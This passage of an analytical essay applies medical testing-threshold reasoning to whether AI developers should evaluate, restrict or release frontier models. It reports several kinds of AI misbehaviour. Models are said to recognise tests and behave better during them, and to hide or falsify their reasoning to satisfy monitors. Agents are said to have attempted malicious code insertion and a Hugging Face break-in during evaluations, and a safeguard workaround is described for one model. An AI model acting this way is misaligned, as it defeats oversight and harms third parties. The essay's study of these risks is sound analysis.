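B should reflect this difference. Suppose a company would notice serious misuse of a hosted model and shut it down after a fifth of the harm had occurred. Restricting the model in advance would then avoid only 9.8 units of harm, so B is 9.8 and the developer should evaluate the model when p is between 2.9% and 21%. For published weights, B is 49 and the developer should evaluate when p is between 0.6% and 5.1%. At p = 7%, the developer should therefore evaluate the hosted version and withhold the weights. If the hosted version goes on sale, users also lose less when the weights are withheld, which lowers the thresholds for the weights further.

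Withholding a model's weights doesn't eliminate the harm, because people can use other models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) accounts for this in a formula for the best length of delay, which subtracts what is lost each year by waiting, the harm that builds up before release and the harm that follows it. If an equally capable model is already free to download, waiting achieves little.

### Private and social thresholds

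In medicine, the same patient gets both the benefit and the harm of treatment. When a dangerous AI model causes harm, most of it falls on people outside the company that developed it, but if the company restricts a harmless model, it loses much of the benefit itself. Suppose the developer bears a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, receives 60% of the benefit, and pays the whole cost of evaluation.

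| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| B | 49 | 4.9 |
| H | 1 | 0.6 |
| T | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Testing threshold | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| Action threshold | 2% | 11% |
| Test-treatment threshold | 5.1% | 22% |

At p = 4%, society would want an evaluation, but the developer would release the model without one. At 15%, society would want the model restricted, but the developer would evaluate it instead.

The developer's estimate of p may also be too low. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, warns that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. If the threshold is also too high, the two errors compound.

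Competition can raise even a public-spirited developer's threshold. Suppose two companies have similar models, each with a 10% probability of serious harm. If both restrict their models, they avoid the harm. If one expects the other to release anyway, restricting its own model might avoid only a tenth of the harm. Its B then falls to 4.9 and its threshold rises from 2% to 17%, so it releases. The other company can reason in the same way. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds partly to prevent this race.

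Making developers pay for more of the harm could bring their action threshold closer to society's. The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit, so a developer that received 60% of the benefit would have society's 2% threshold if it also bore 60% of the harm. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability works least well for the largest harms.

Another option is to give someone else the decision. Quartz (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require independent testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous ones. The public will blame officials for a disaster they allowed, but hardly anyone will notice the benefits lost when they block a model, so officials could set the threshold for blocking too low. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) says the Trump administration already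 regularly prevents model releases, on criteria it hasn't specified. Without those criteria, outsiders can't work out how the government weighs B against H.

### Published proposals

Many proposals start from the probability and severity of harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes risk thresholds as explicit limits on the likelihood and size of harm in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It regards the amount of computing used in training as at best a first filter. Participants at a meeting convened by AIGI (2025) discussed tiers of expected harm, each with its own required precautions. One argument for tiers was that they force people to decide how much risk they will accept.

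AI companies have mostly avoided deciding how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts them with the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between these limits, an operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonable, whereas the middle zone in medicine calls for further testing. AI companies instead use capability thresholds, which trigger precautions when a model can do a certain thing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 7% for setting a risk tolerance, and recommended stating the maximum acceptable risk as a probability and a severity.

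A capability threshold is like a cutoff on a blood test. Whoever set it must have had some view of p, B and H, but readers can't tell from the cutoff what that view was. Anterola and colleagues compare the companies' wording on cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm, OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, and the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 has no threshold for cyberattacks.

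A model reaches their own lowest threshold for cyberattacks if it can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed budget. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, so the remaining question is where to set the higher thresholds. To avoid acting on one lucky attempt, they count the threshold as reached only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero, but with the interval they chose, a single success always meets that condition. They intend the threshold to prompt closer scrutiny and stronger safeguards, and leave the decision to release to a fuller assessment.

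Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* presents thresholds for intolerable risk as one of the few mechanisms that might lead a company to refuse a release. Amodei has become more willing to support binding rules. He wrote in June 2026 that laws written in advance in 2023 and 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks, so Anthropic favored requiring companies to disclose information. By November he was proposing legislation that would include risk assessments, testing, auditing and limits on the pace of development.

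The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed limiting existential risk to 1% per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. By the formula for the action threshold, this limit implies that an existential catastrophe is 99 times as bad as a needless month of restriction, or about as bad as eight years of delay. Hardly anyone would value humanity's future so low, so the limit makes more sense as a concession to competition between countries. The group estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading one stopped, after which continuing the pause would prevent less harm.

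In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a developer could keep to roughly that limit without falling more than a year behind schedule. In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The developer can instead put all its computing power into safety research at first, then follow the original development plan late. Because computing power keeps growing, the delayed plan takes a smaller share of it and leaves more for safety. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to meet both limits, the risk falls to 8% and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. If it is much less productive, no plan can meet both limits, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

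## How much a safety evaluation can tell

The example in the last section assumed an evaluation that catches 70% of dangerous models and clears 90% of harmless ones. Those figures were invented because nobody has measured the real ones. Medical researchers can try a test on patients known to be sick, but no comparable group of dangerous AI models exists. The nearest substitute is a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so they can check whether a test finds it.

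Model organisms probably make tests look more sensitive than they are. A planted fault may be easier to spot than one that arises by accident, as advanced disease is easier to detect than early disease. Samples are also small. If an evaluation found the fault in seven models out of ten, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

### Sensitivity and the middle zone

That range runs from an excellent evaluation to a nearly useless one. With B = 49, H = 1, T = 0.1 and a specificity of 90%, as before, the results are:

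| Sensitivity | Testing threshold | Test-treatment threshold | Net gain from evaluating at p = 2% | p after a clean result, starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 13.8% | 0.68 | 0.2% |
| 70% | 0.6% | 5.1% | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 3.1% | 0.29 | 1.1% |
| 30% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 0.10 | 1.6% |
| 20% | No middle zone | No middle zone | Just below 0 | 1.8% |

A less sensitive evaluation raises the lower threshold because it finds fewer dangerous models for the same cost. It lowers the upper threshold because a clean result is less reassuring. The two thresholds meet at a sensitivity of about 20.2%. Below that, more testing of the same kind isn't worth its cost, and a developer with only this kind of evaluation should release the model if p is under 2% and restrict it otherwise. A different kind of test might still be worthwhile. If the false alarm rate fell from 10% to 1%, an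 evaluation with a sensitivity of 20% would be worth running when p is between 1.1% and 2.2%.

A developer who overestimates an evaluation's sensitivity can do worse than one who never tests. For example, a developer might evaluate a model with p = 4%, thinking that the evaluation catches 70% of dangerous models when it really catches 30%. After a clean result, the developer puts p at 1.4% and releases the model, but the correct p is 3.1%, which is above the 2% action threshold. Compared with immediate release, evaluating this model gains 0.39 units on average, while restricting it without a test would have gained 1.00.

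### Models that recognize tests

An AI model may behave differently if it can tell a test from real use. Suppose an evaluation would catch 70% of dangerous models, but some of them recognize the test and behave well until it ends. If 57% do so, sensitivity falls to 30%. If more than about 71% do, the evaluation isn't worth running at any p.

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The area under the curve ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) replicated the finding in 37 open models.

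These scores measure what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. The scores also depend on which transcripts are compared. All the models found conversations written by Claude models most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in ratings.

Whether a model recognizes a test matters to an evaluator only if this changes its behavior, and the evidence on that conflicts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which a model's stated belief that it was being tested made it refuse more requests, and another in which reasoning about evaluation made models act covertly less often. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding remarks about being tested to open models' reasoning, or removing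 them, changed the models' answers very little.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* discusses an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. The result fits the explanation that the model had behaved better because it recognized the tests, but the suppressed features might also support ordinary caution.

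A model's recognition that it is being tested can also cause false alarms. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as tests of its ability than when it treated them as tests of its limits. So the same evaluation could miss a dangerous model and wrongly flag a harmless one that took it for a test of ability.

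Evaluators can't solve this by reading a model's reasoning for remarks about tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often when a task looked like a test. They then removed every remark about tests that they could detect in the reasoning. The main model still had a 7% gap between test and real conditions, and a smaller model had a 65% gap.

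Anthropic instead looks at its models' internal signals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these signals linked recognition of a test to something the model chose to do in 32% of audit transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the behavior changed, or in which direction.

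If all of those 43% hid a fault that the audit would otherwise have caught, and each model had only one transcript, sensitivity would fall from 70% to 40% and the middle zone would run from 1.0% to 2.6%. A real audit uses many transcripts, and it would still flag a model that showed its fault in any of the others. This is less reassuring if models mostly recognise the tests that matter most, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions a benchmark on which models responded more to safety tests than to tests of ability.

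### Abilities that evaluators fail to draw out

An evaluation can also miss an ability because the evaluators gave the model too little time or computing power. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran several models through the simulated 32-step network attack described earlier. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 16. Scores were still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), so an attacker who used more tokens might get further.

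Safeguards also hide a model's abilities from outside testers. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI had nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions refused. Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of its tasks went to the weaker fallback model. These results are useful evidence about the safeguards, but almost no evidence about what the model could do if someone got past them.

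### Tasks that are too easy

When a model solves nearly every task in an evaluation, its score no longer shows how capable it is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026 and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). It judged the model to be roughly on trend, relying partly on information from Anthropic.

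A saturated test has no good cutoff. If evaluators treat a near-perfect score as an alarm, they will flag every strong model, harmless or not, and specificity will be very low. If they don't, they will miss the dangerous models.

Grading challenges by difficulty makes an evaluation more informative if the grades are accurate. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" grade, so the suite still had room to register a stronger model. But the hard challenges were apparently no harder for Sol than the easy ones.

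### The hardest simulated network

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its most difficult test of hacking ability. The test is a simulated network belonging to an invented company that does sensitive research. In earlier tests AISI had planted a weak route for models to find. Here it planted none, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical times and costs:

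| Model | Completed runs | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | All failed | 0 | | |

The result leaves little doubt about the ability itself. If GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of success in each run were below 78%, twelve successes in a row would happen less than one time in 20. Knowing it was in a simulation wouldn't explain the result, because the model would still have had to find a way in. AISI says the result supports OpenAI's own "Critical" rating, which a model can receive under OpenAI's definition by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

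AISI tested the model with its safeguards switched off, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could get the released model to do. In the terms of the example, the evaluation settled whether the model is capable, and p then depends mostly on whether the safeguards hold. If serious harm followed whenever they failed, the developer would need to estimate the chance of failure at below 2% to prefer release to restriction, and below 0.6% to release without evaluating the safeguards further.

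The network also had automated defenses but no security team watching it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the test therefore can't show whether a model would escape detection, keep its access or do real damage. A setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. These differences from a real attack leave B uncertain, since a model that defenders usually catch would do much less harm than one they usually miss.

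Sol's failures are weaker evidence of inability than Astra's successes are of ability. AISI says that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, and describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A test like this gives few false positives for ability, but its sensitivity is unknown.

### What the test costs

Twelve runs at the median price cost about $2,000, but Zero Energy took five months to build. The first models strong enough to solve it did so every time. If building it had delayed a release by five months, T would have been 0.42, and the evaluation would have needed a sensitivity above 53% to be worth doing. Evaluators therefore have to build tests before the models are ready, and may have to build a harder one each time.

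Testing can also be dangerous. During a routine AISI evaluation with internet access, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of actual harm. In the example, each 0.1% chance that an evaluation does 49 units of harm adds about 0.05 to T. With a sensitivity of 30%, a 0.2% chance is enough to close the middle zone. Cutting off the internet, as AISI did for Zero Energy, lowers this risk but makes the test less like real use, so the model may find it easier to recognize the test.

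### Evaluators with inside access

Evaluators learn more when the developer gives them more access. For METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. It also provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had also received unredacted internal documents for an earlier review of a risk report. Amodei wants to give embedded evaluators access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

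In the example, if inside access raised sensitivity from 30% to 70%, the middle zone would widen from 1.4%–2.3% to 0.6%–5.1%. At p = 2%, the improvement would be worth 0.39 units, or about 20 weeks of a harmless model's benefit, which would justify a good deal of extra delay. The size of the increase in sensitivity is a guess, but people with inside access do find problems. An exercise that METR described in March 2026 found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its agents, though none seriously undermined the company's main claims about sabotage risk.

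Evaluators give up some independence in exchange for inside access. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's work on its later model, Mythos 5.2, before METR signed off on the final text. The public also has few ways to check the company's own figures. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. It also found that the card's headline was reassuring even though the card reported some declines in safety, including AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. Inside access can improve a developer's estimate of p without improving anyone else's, unless the evaluators are free to publish what they find.

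### Watching after release

Monitoring a released model tracks real use rather than an imitation of it, so it can find dangers that the evaluators missed, but only after some harm has begun. In the last section's example, a company would notice serious misuse of a hosted model and shut it down after a fifth of the harm, which lowered B to 9.8. With an evaluation that catches only 30% of dangerous models, the middle zone would then run from 6.6% to 10.3%. A model with p = 5% falls below that range, so the developer should release it untested and rely on monitoring.

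This conclusion depends heavily on the monitoring. If the company noticed the misuse only half the time, B would be 29.4, the zone would run from 2.2% to 3.7%, and the same model should stay restricted. The company therefore needs to estimate the sensitivity of its monitoring, for example by planting attacks. If it publishes the weights, it can't monitor how the model is used.

An assessment that looked settled can also change with experience. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", explaining that recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

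Real use can also improve the next evaluation. Li and colleagues describe a method from OpenAI researchers that takes a real conversation, deletes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages this way, traces of the original model remained and affected how much the conversations seemed like tests.

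## Actual decisions to restrict, delay or release AI models

AI developers have had to decide whether to restrict, evaluate or release models without knowing how sensitive their tests are or having agreed values for B and H. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government have made several such decisions publicly since 2025.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Its policy at the time sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to a magazine article reposted on Readwise, an ASL-3 system could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use a weapon. A model at that level needed stronger protection against theft and against users who trick it into giving dangerous information. Until those protections were ready, Anthropic had to weaken the model, block some of its answers or withhold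 it.

Anthropic had shown that every earlier model fell short of ASL-3, but it couldn't show this for Opus 4. In one of its tests, people drew up plans for obtaining a biological weapon, and those who had Opus 4's help scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic didn't conclude that Opus 4 had reached ASL-3, but it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It went on studying the model and said it might relax the safeguards if they proved unnecessary.

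This restriction was provisional, and its filters covered a narrow range of questions about weapons, so most users lost nothing and H was small. A small H gives a low action threshold, which makes "act unless you can rule it out" a reasonable rule. The rule would do much more harm if acting meant withholding the whole model. The same article describes an earlier model that Anthropic's staff feared might be ASL-3. They tested it for almost a week, decided it was weaker than they had feared, and released it slightly late.

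### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners working on cyber defense, based on the software flaws the model had found. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that the model found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

More testing of the model's abilities would have been worth little, because its abilities were not in doubt. Anthropic lacked a safeguard that would stop the public from using those abilities for attacks. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's account that Anthropic had its first models of this class in February and made one generally available only in June, once its safeguards against cyberattacks were stronger. Amodei estimated that the company gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was answering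 a critic of the company's safety record, so he had a reason to stress the sacrifice.

The policy Anthropic adopted in February contained no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company made this restriction on its own judgment. In October it said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so by then withholding Mythos would have prevented much less harm.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

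In June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5, with request filters, for the public and Mythos 5, without the safeguards, for selected users. A few days later the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone.

The administration said that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to the commentator thezvi in *AI #173*, Amazon had told officials that Fable would find security flaws in code if a user asked it to fix the code. Fable refused direct requests to hack, but anyone could then work out how to exploit the flaws it had found. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were already on sale, easily found the same flaws.

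That last detail matters most for the threshold, because it makes B small. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, said almost nobody in his field believed the action had a factual basis. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* presents the case for the government. Anthropic had itself judged Mythos 5 too dangerous for the public without safeguards, so if users could easily get past Fable's safeguards, Fable would be about as dangerous. That reasoning is sound, but the demonstration showed only that Fable would do what older models did. The government needed evidence that the same trick drew out abilities that only Mythos had.

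The administration said Fable could return once Anthropic had fixed the problem. thezvi calls that impossible, because a model that can repair insecure code must be able to find its vulnerabilities. If so, no useful model could pass the government's test. Two weeks after the block, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable stayed offline.

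Restoring the more dangerous version first makes sense, though it looks backward, because giving it to vetted defenders adds little danger. But Fable's filters should also have kept the danger low, unless they were nearly useless. Later Fable models are on general sale, so the restriction on the public version didn't last.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the 30-day review

On the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. There were about 20, whom OpenAI didn't name. OpenAI said that Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and didn't cross the company's own risk threshold. One reason it gave for caution was that the model might behave unexpectedly when combined with other tools. The AI Security Institute later found that Sol failed every attempt on the hardest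 simulated network, which fits OpenAI's assessment but can't prove it.

OpenAI expected broader availability "in the coming weeks" and said that this kind of government process shouldn't become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were deciding company by company who got access, with no law, process or oversight.

Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a review of the most advanced models, with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA among the testers. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) quotes the order's main terms. Agencies would develop classified tests to decide which models counted as a "covered frontier model". Developers of those models could then give the government confidential access for up to 30 days before releasing them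 to "other trusted partners". Participation was voluntary, and the framework was unfinished when the government blocked Fable.

Press accounts describe the 30 days as falling before public release. The quoted wording is stricter because it puts them before any outside partner gets access. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview about two months before the public had a model of that class, so a review under the quoted wording would have started much earlier.

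A thirty-day delay is slightly shorter than the five weeks assumed in the illustrative calculation, so it is tolerable if the tests are reasonably good. The order also fixes the length of the review in advance, unlike the export controls on Fable. But the cutoff for a covered model is classified, so outsiders can't compare it with a company's own threshold or tell whether a model went unreviewed because it was too weak to be covered or because its developer declined to take part.

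### OpenAI's pause in training

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. *OpenAI Warns Astra Model May Hit Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused some internal activities and planned more tests, tighter security and work with government agencies and safety groups. As with Opus 4, the developer acted because it couldn't rule out the danger, but this time the restriction applied inside the company, before the model was released.

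Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason, the July incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* adds that OpenAI's largest planned run remained suspended while smaller runs and evaluations continued. The smaller runs let OpenAI watch how the models behaved and check its safeguards at lower risk before it committed to the large one.

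*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI runs this monitoring throughout training, whether or not the model is dangerous, so the extra computing counts as the burden of a safeguard rather than of a single test. Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*).

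*急踩刹车* (刘, 2026), a Chinese business report, relays two objections from people who doubted the pause. They said that people outside the company can't see what evidence would show that the safeguards are good enough, and that a safety pause can be a convenient explanation for a training run that went badly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect more distant ones. OpenAI has since put GPT-6 Astra on general sale, although it rates that model Critical. The rating therefore led to more safeguards and a short delay.

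### Anthropic's delays of November 30

Amodei's essay of November 30 describes two delays that some press accounts treat as one. In the paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model.

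According to the same essay, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, which weren't yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It planned to try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models.

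Pretraining creates the model, so delaying it can't produce test results on that model. Anthropic was trying to lower p before the model existed. The pause on releases is more like the decision about Mythos Preview, where a safeguard was missing. Only the limit on staff use clearly gave time for more evaluation.

Critics have tried to work out how much the delays achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports estimates from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model:

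| Measure | Estimated delay to dangerous or very advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks later | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 to 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 to 5 months |

The six-week delay has so little effect because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and the figures are medians of wide ranges. They also don't measure the main benefit Anthropic claimed. If the purpose is to protect the weights from theft, the delay's value depends on how much more secure they are in January, which nobody outside the company can measure yet.

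It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and was about to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. If so, it gave up little. Amodei considers six weeks a lot, partly because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Investors don't seem to have seen the delay as a serious loss, though other news can also move a newly listed stock.

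### Deadlines and defaults

| Decision | What was to end it | What applied until then |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Evidence that the model was below ASL-3 | Release with stricter safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Stronger safeguards against cyberattacks | Partners only |
| Fable 5 | A fix that satisfied the government | No access |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Wider release "in the coming weeks" | Approved customers only |
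| June order | 30 days at most | Confidential government access |
| OpenAI's training of its next models | Two weeks | No reinforcement learning |
| OpenAI's largest training run | Better safeguards | Run on hold |
| Anthropic's pretraining | Satisfactory progress by January | No pretraining |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model in research | 14 days | No such use |

Most of these decisions keep some form of restriction in place until a condition is met rather than until a set date. That suits a developer that controls its own evidence. Anthropic's pretraining delay has both a date and a condition, since Amodei said the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January. But Anthropic wants to resume training and is also the one judging whether it has made enough progress.

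Fable's case had the same default but a worse condition. The government decided when the model could return and required evidence from Anthropic, but the two disagreed about whether such evidence could exist. The June order has the opposite weakness, because it is voluntary and a developer can presumably release its model after 30 days even if the testers haven't finished. A thorough evaluation of a new kind of danger may take much longer than 30 days to build, as Zero Energy did.

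### What the companies' frameworks state

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company began rewriting in August 2026, has two levels. A model rated "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it releases such a model. A model rated "Critical" could open up entirely new routes to severe harm and needs such safeguards during development as well. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified what safeguards the Critical level required.

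The framework also defines the size of a severe harm: thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is most of what B requires, but the framework doesn't give a probability. OpenAI reportedly earned $6.7 billion in the three months to June 2026, or about $2.2 billion a month. As a rough calculation, if a severe harm costs $200 billion, even stopping all sales for a month would be worthwhile to remove a 1.1% chance of one. Delaying a single model costs OpenAI much less, because it goes on selling the others, though this calculation leaves out what users lose. Without a stated probability, two people at OpenAI could agree that a model is High and still disagree about whether its safeguards have reduced the risk "sufficiently".

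Anthropic's policy changed more. Earlier versions committed the company to pause training or release if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, a stopping rule without numerical thresholds. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic dropped its promise to do this alone, arguing that the world would be no safer if the most careful developer stopped while others went on. The new policy relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed pretraining. The company could still stop under the new policy, but outsiders could no longer use the policy to predict when it would.

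Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to additional expected harm but doesn't set a figure. None of these three documents estimates the loss from a month of delay, so neither a testing threshold nor a test-treatment threshold could be calculated from them. They leave release decisions to the company's judgment.

Both companies now want governments to adopt rules of the same type. Amodei proposes blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. In a post the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that progress past successive thresholds should require proof of sufficient safeguards (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). Amodei also wants a defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".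 Lifland supports giving governments this power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so weak. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which officials could check without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is.

### Models that may never be released

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (November 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others thought the companies should keep such models for internal use or stop training new ones. The sources were anonymous and too few to show how common each view is among thousands of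 employees.

Their main fear is that models might deceive the people testing them. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Mills's sources also described internal models that hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy monitors. If a model can fool every test, there is no longer a middle zone in which further testing is useful, and the developer has to choose between release and restriction on its starting estimate of the risk alone.

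Deciding never to release a model requires a stronger claim than deciding not to release it now, because it implies that no future test will be harder to fool and that no safeguard will lower the risk enough. Neither is known. Research into models' internal activity could give developers evidence that doesn't depend on what a model says or does during a test. A developer can also lift a restriction later. Uncertainty about future tests is therefore a good reason to wait, but a weak reason to rule out release permanently.

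Delaying a release has drawbacks, and some of them grow with time. An unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped with hundreds of other proofs. The companies could publish those results without releasing the models, so the public got part of the benefit, but it missed whatever millions of other users would have done with the models. thezvi discusses the worry that if only a few companies have the strongest models, they may outcompete everyone else. A restriction by one company also prevents less harm as rivals catch up.

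Anthropic replied to Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face attack supports this, since unreleased models carried it out. It also shows that the simple comparison between restricting and releasing is wrong to count the harm of restriction as zero. A developer can also stop using the model altogether.

In the invented example used earlier, releasing a harmless model does 1 unit of good and releasing a dangerous one does 49 units of harm. Suppose that internal use keeps 30% of the good. If it also keeps 5% of the harm, because the main danger is misuse by outsiders, internal use is the best choice when p is between about 1.5% and 11%. The company should release the model if p is below that range and shelve it if p is above. If internal use keeps 40% of the harm, because the main danger is that the model escapes its developers' control, internal use is never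 the best choice. The company should then release the model if p is below 2% and shelve it otherwise.

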